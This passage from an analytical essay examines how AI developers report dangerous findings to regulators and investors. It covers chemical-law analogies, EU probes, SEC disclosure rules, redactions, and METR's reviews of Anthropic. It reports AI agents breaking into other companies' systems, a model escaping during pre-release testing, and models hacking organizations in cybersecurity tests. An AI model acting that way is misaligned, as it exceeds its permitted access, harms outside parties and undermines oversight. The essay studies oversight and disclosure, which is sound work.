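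Under the EPA's 1978 policy statement, whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. These are the same two factors as in *Basic*, applied to people's health instead of the company's value. The agency told companies not to consider a chemical's economic benefits or the cost of restricting it. For very serious effects such as cancer and birth defects, it gave relatively little weight to how many people were exposed.

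A similar rule for AI would fill the gap in the state laws. The biologists who found on January 10 that an internal model could help make a pathogen would have to report it within 30 days, even if the company never released the model. An ambiguous result could also qualify, and the company couldn't wait until it was certain, because the information only has to reasonably support the conclusion.

The chemical rule also shows how such a duty can fail. In 1981 DuPont learned from blood tests that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA accused the company of withholding this and other information from the agency for years. In 2005 DuPont, which then had annual sales of more than $25 billion, settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

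Other companies had also held back results. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for overdue reports in the early 1990s, chemical companies handed over more than 10,000 studies. Some had probably misunderstood the rule, since the meaning of "substantial risk" is open to dispute. It would be even more open to dispute for an AI developer, because toxicologists have standard animal tests and decades of results to compare them with, while many capability evaluations are only a year or two old. The law would be less vague if it also listed findings that always require a report, such as a model crossing the developer's own threshold for biological weapons.

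A duty that depends on having information can also discourage companies from looking for it. The chemical law deals with this partly by letting the EPA order companies to run tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but mostly lets them choose which evaluations to run.

### The federal bills

Three major proposals on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the news publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

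The three proposals would probably change what developers report in different ways. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company would presumably have to submit its evidence first, even if the danger would cost investors little. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see an alarming result without waiting for anyone to decide that it was reportable. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on reporting would depend more on what the new regulator asked for.

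### The EU's planned investigations

The first serious test of these reporting duties may soon come in the EU. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month into agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

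Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model's escape during a test before its release. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that this exempted the escaped model, and that the company therefore had no duty to report the incident.

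The Commission could point out that the code calls for signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. The exemption would also matter less for a model already on sale when it escaped. If the companies' argument succeeds, the EU will have detailed information about models on the market and much less about internal ones. California and New York at least cover internal models through quarterly summaries.

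The investigations could matter to investors even before they produce a result. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have annual revenue of about $67 billion. A fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion, more than its implied profit for the quarter. The Commission may well impose a smaller fine or none, but Anthropic now has to consider whether its investors need to know about the risk. An incident that physically harmed nobody could therefore become financially material because a safety regulator investigated it.

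### Telling regulators and investors different things

Companies now describe the same models to several audiences, in documents that different teams may write. Investors' lawyers can use any differences between these documents as evidence of fraud.

According to Cooley's account of the Cruise case, the company publicly suggested after the 2023 accident that its car had stopped on impact. The public learned the full account only after California's motor vehicle agency suspended Cruise's permit. In its 2025 ruling, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that Cruise had meant to deceive investors.

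Cruise faced more legal risk from a defined technical term than from a general description. Its executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. It let the claims about "Level 4" proceed because an industry standard defines that term and the court could check the cars against it. An AI developer that told investors its model posed no "catastrophic risk" would be similarly exposed, because two state laws now define that phrase.

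The word "material" could also mislead investors. Suppose the chief executive says on an earnings call that the company has "no material safety issues", meaning none that would noticeably affect its finances. The week before, the company sent California a confidential summary describing a material risk that an internal model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both statements could be correct under the law each was written for, but a shareholder who later read the summary could still fairly argue that the call was misleading.

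Investors may not see the summary for a long time. California exempts these documents from its public records law, and shareholders usually can't get them early in a lawsuit. But a whistleblower could reveal the contents, or the danger could become public after an accident, as it did at Cruise. Connecticut's new AI law may also make it harder for senior executives to say they didn't know. As Cooley explains, the law requires large frontier developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of employees' reports about catastrophic risk.

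A company can reduce the risk of lawsuits over inconsistency by having one group check everything it says about a model and by using each term the same way for every audience. Making its reports to regulators as bland as its statements to investors would also protect it, but the regulator would lose the detail it needs. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is meant to make candor safer, but an American court hearing a shareholder lawsuit wouldn't have to treat the report as harmless.

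*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in July 2026 and not yet law, would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would see unredacted documents and everything the company had sent to the state, then assess whether the company's statements to the public or the government were inconsistent with its own findings. It would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report. Investors could read the summary, so they would find out much sooner if a developer had reassured them while warning the state.

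## Findings that are dangerous to publish

A safety regulator can keep a developer's report confidential, but anyone can read what a listed company files with the SEC. If a filing explained how a model had helped testers make a pathogen, people who want to make one could read it. Under *Basic*, the need for secrecy doesn't make a fact immaterial, so any protection for such details has to come from other rules.

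### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. Both restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

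*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. The findings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research.

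The government disclosed the discoveries on December 2 without giving details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with rumors, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares soared.

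Confirmation from outside the companies may have helped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer said the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat.

That same week Anthropic published separate research on newer encryption standards, and independent cryptographers concluded that the attack it described was only theoretical. Publishing that work while withholding the work on systems already in use seems sensible, because experts could check the published result without criminals gaining anything they could use.

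Secrecy probably won't work for long, because other laboratories may find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027. Other organizations mostly need to know what to switch to and how soon, which the government can tell them without explaining how an attack would work.

The case also raises the question of whether Anthropic should have disclosed the discovery to investors who bought shares in its November offering, after the conversations with the government had begun. The weaknesses were probably immaterial to these investors, since the affected cryptography is used by everybody and Anthropic doesn't make its money by breaking codes. An investor could argue, citing *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, that the discovery was material because it showed how capable the unreleased models were. Withholding the dates may stop rivals from learning how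 quickly such research goes, but it also makes it harder for a shareholder to establish what Anthropic knew when it sold the shares.

### General wording

General wording can solve much of the problem because investors and attackers want different information. Suppose an AI company delays its flagship model after finding that it could help people attack widely used encryption. Investors need to know how long the delay will last and whether later models may need similar work. The company could tell them that testing had revealed cybersecurity capabilities that require stronger safeguards. An attacker would want the prompts and the model's reasoning, which investors don't need for a forecast.

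OpenAI did something like this with Astra while preparing to go public. It announced the "Critical" finding but initially limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Describing a finding in general terms doesn't help when revealing that it exists is dangerous. Suppose testers discover a way past the safeguards of a model already on sale, and engineers need six weeks to fix the flaw. Even a vague warning would give people a reason to look for it. The company can often wait, because no 8-K item specifically requires it to report the discovery and its next periodic report may not be due for more than six weeks. But if the company is about to sell shares and the flaw is material, it has to disclose the flaw or postpone the sale.

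If journalists ask about the safeguards in the meantime, the company could say "no comment", which the Supreme Court treated in *Basic* as generally equivalent to silence. It couldn't say that the safeguards were sound. "No comment" also gives the secret away unless the company gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide.

### Confidential treatment

A company can ask the SEC to keep part of a filed document confidential. Companies mostly do this for contracts, for example to hide the price in a supply agreement. Since 2019, they have been able to redact parts of many contracts without asking first. Either way, they can generally hide only immaterial information.

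Confidential treatment is nearly useless for keeping a dangerous finding out of public filings. A company usually doesn't have to file an immaterial finding, and the SEC is very unlikely to let it withhold a material one. Confidential treatment might help a developer that had to file its contract with a biosecurity laboratory, because the developer could redact the description of the tests.

SEC rules forbid companies from including classified information in their filings, even if it is material. But under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. A result that a developer produced on its own may not qualify, and an informal request from the NSA to keep quiet would not make it classified.

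### Regulation FD

Regulation FD forbids a listed company from privately giving material news to market professionals, such as analysts and fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If an executive discloses such news by accident, the company has to publish it within 24 hours or before the next day's trading starts, whichever is later. A listed developer therefore couldn't warn only its ten largest shareholders about a dangerous finding.

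The regulation restricts which people a company can tell about a finding first, but it doesn't require the company to publish a finding that it has told no investor about. The regulation also lets the company brief the NSA, an outside evaluator, a hospital, or a shareholder who expressly agrees to keep the finding confidential. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, could sign such an agreement to help fix a flaw. It would then have to avoid trading Anthropic's shares while the flaw was secret and material.

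People who know a secret could also profit by trading shares in other companies. Someone who knew about the cryptography findings in November could have bought cybersecurity shares before they rose sharply. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a California jury in 2024 found a drug-company executive liable for buying options in a similar company after learning confidentially that his employer was about to be sold. A developer would be wise to restrict its staff's trading in any company that a finding might affect.

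### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule comes closest to dealing with dangerous disclosures directly. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material and, if it is, file an 8-K within four business days of that decision. The company describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on its business, but may leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

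The company can delay the report if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and can be extended by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days if the risk is to national security. To delay beyond 120 days, the company would need special permission from the SEC.

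AT&T used this provision in 2024. In April it learned that hackers had copied records of nearly all its wireless customers' calls and texts. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T reported the theft in July.

The rule wouldn't cover most evaluation results. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event on or through the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. The theft of a model's weights would qualify, but the discovery that a model can find weaknesses in cryptography would not, because it involves no unauthorized event.

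A similar delay would be useful in the AI item that Strauss and colleagues proposed for Form 8-K, mainly because an official outside the company would decide whether secrecy is justified. But 120 days could easily be too short. Even counting only from the government's announcement on December 2, Anthropic and OpenAI may need almost seven months to replace their own encryption. Instructions for making a pathogen may never become safe to publish. It therefore makes more sense to set a time limit on withholding the fact that a finding exists than on withholding its details.

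### Full access for a few

Developers can also give the details to a few trusted people and publish a redacted version. Anthropic did this with its August 2026 risk report, which has a section on the scope of its redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

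California's SB 53 lets developers redact information from the documents it requires them to publish if the redaction protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with different levels of access. For the part about misaligned models, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers still have to trust that knowing about the veto didn't lead METR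 to soften anything in advance.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

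With this deeper access, METR assessed the risks of automating AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The private version of the August report was also less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible.

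If Anthropic published the same sentence now that its shares are listed, an investor would probably struggle to challenge it under *Omnicare*, because the private estimate mostly supports it. A safety official would still have wanted to know about the doubt, because it concerned whether the company had reached a point where it had promised to take more care.

### Secrets that protect the company

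Critics of this arrangement object that a company that decides what is too dangerous to publish can also hide whatever is embarrassing. Anthropic's explained redactions give this objection some support. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined five redactions in an earlier report. Anthropic had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

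The redactions in November were much more extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid publishing information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information could make the public safer by preventing a race between developers, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

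But the August report revealed things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's protections against biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised this candor and took it as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version can't check for such omissions, so someone else has to.

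A useful check is to let reviewers say when a company has removed something and whether the removal affected their conclusions. METR was allowed to do this in November. In March it also judged whether each redaction was justified, whether it fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it was "material" to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR used "material" much as the European code does, to mean important to the argument about safety. It found that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the five redacted passages, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

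Reviewers can also find problems by asking for original records instead of a company's summary. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while gathering records for METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

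None of this helps much if the reviewer depends on the company. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and too close to Anthropic. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic gave up its veto, but METR still seems to lack the authority of government bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss.

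Government secrecy needs checks too. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA might also want to keep a weakness secret to use against other countries. If officials secretly blocked the invented company's flagship, the lost sales would probably be material, and its investors might hear only that the launch was late.

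### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making outside review more like a financial audit. Its main argument is that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor would check the company's safety claims against those details. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

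The proposal would address some of Gyges's complaints. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies.

Several contributors to the proposal work for METR or other organizations that assess AI systems, so they could benefit from a requirement for more audits. But they acknowledge that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier developers.

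An audit could give investors a conclusion they can trust without publishing evidence that attackers could use. A listed company's prospectus already includes an accountant's opinion on its financial statements, but not the accountant's working papers. A safety auditor could give a similar opinion on whether the company's statements about dangerous capabilities match its test results.

However, the auditor would take on a serious legal risk. Under Section 11, investors can sue an expert who consents to the use of an opinion in a prospectus if that opinion was materially misleading. The expert can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably, so the threat should encourage careful work. But one lawsuit over an offering as large as Anthropic's could ruin an organization of METR's size, which might reasonably refuse to let the company use its name.
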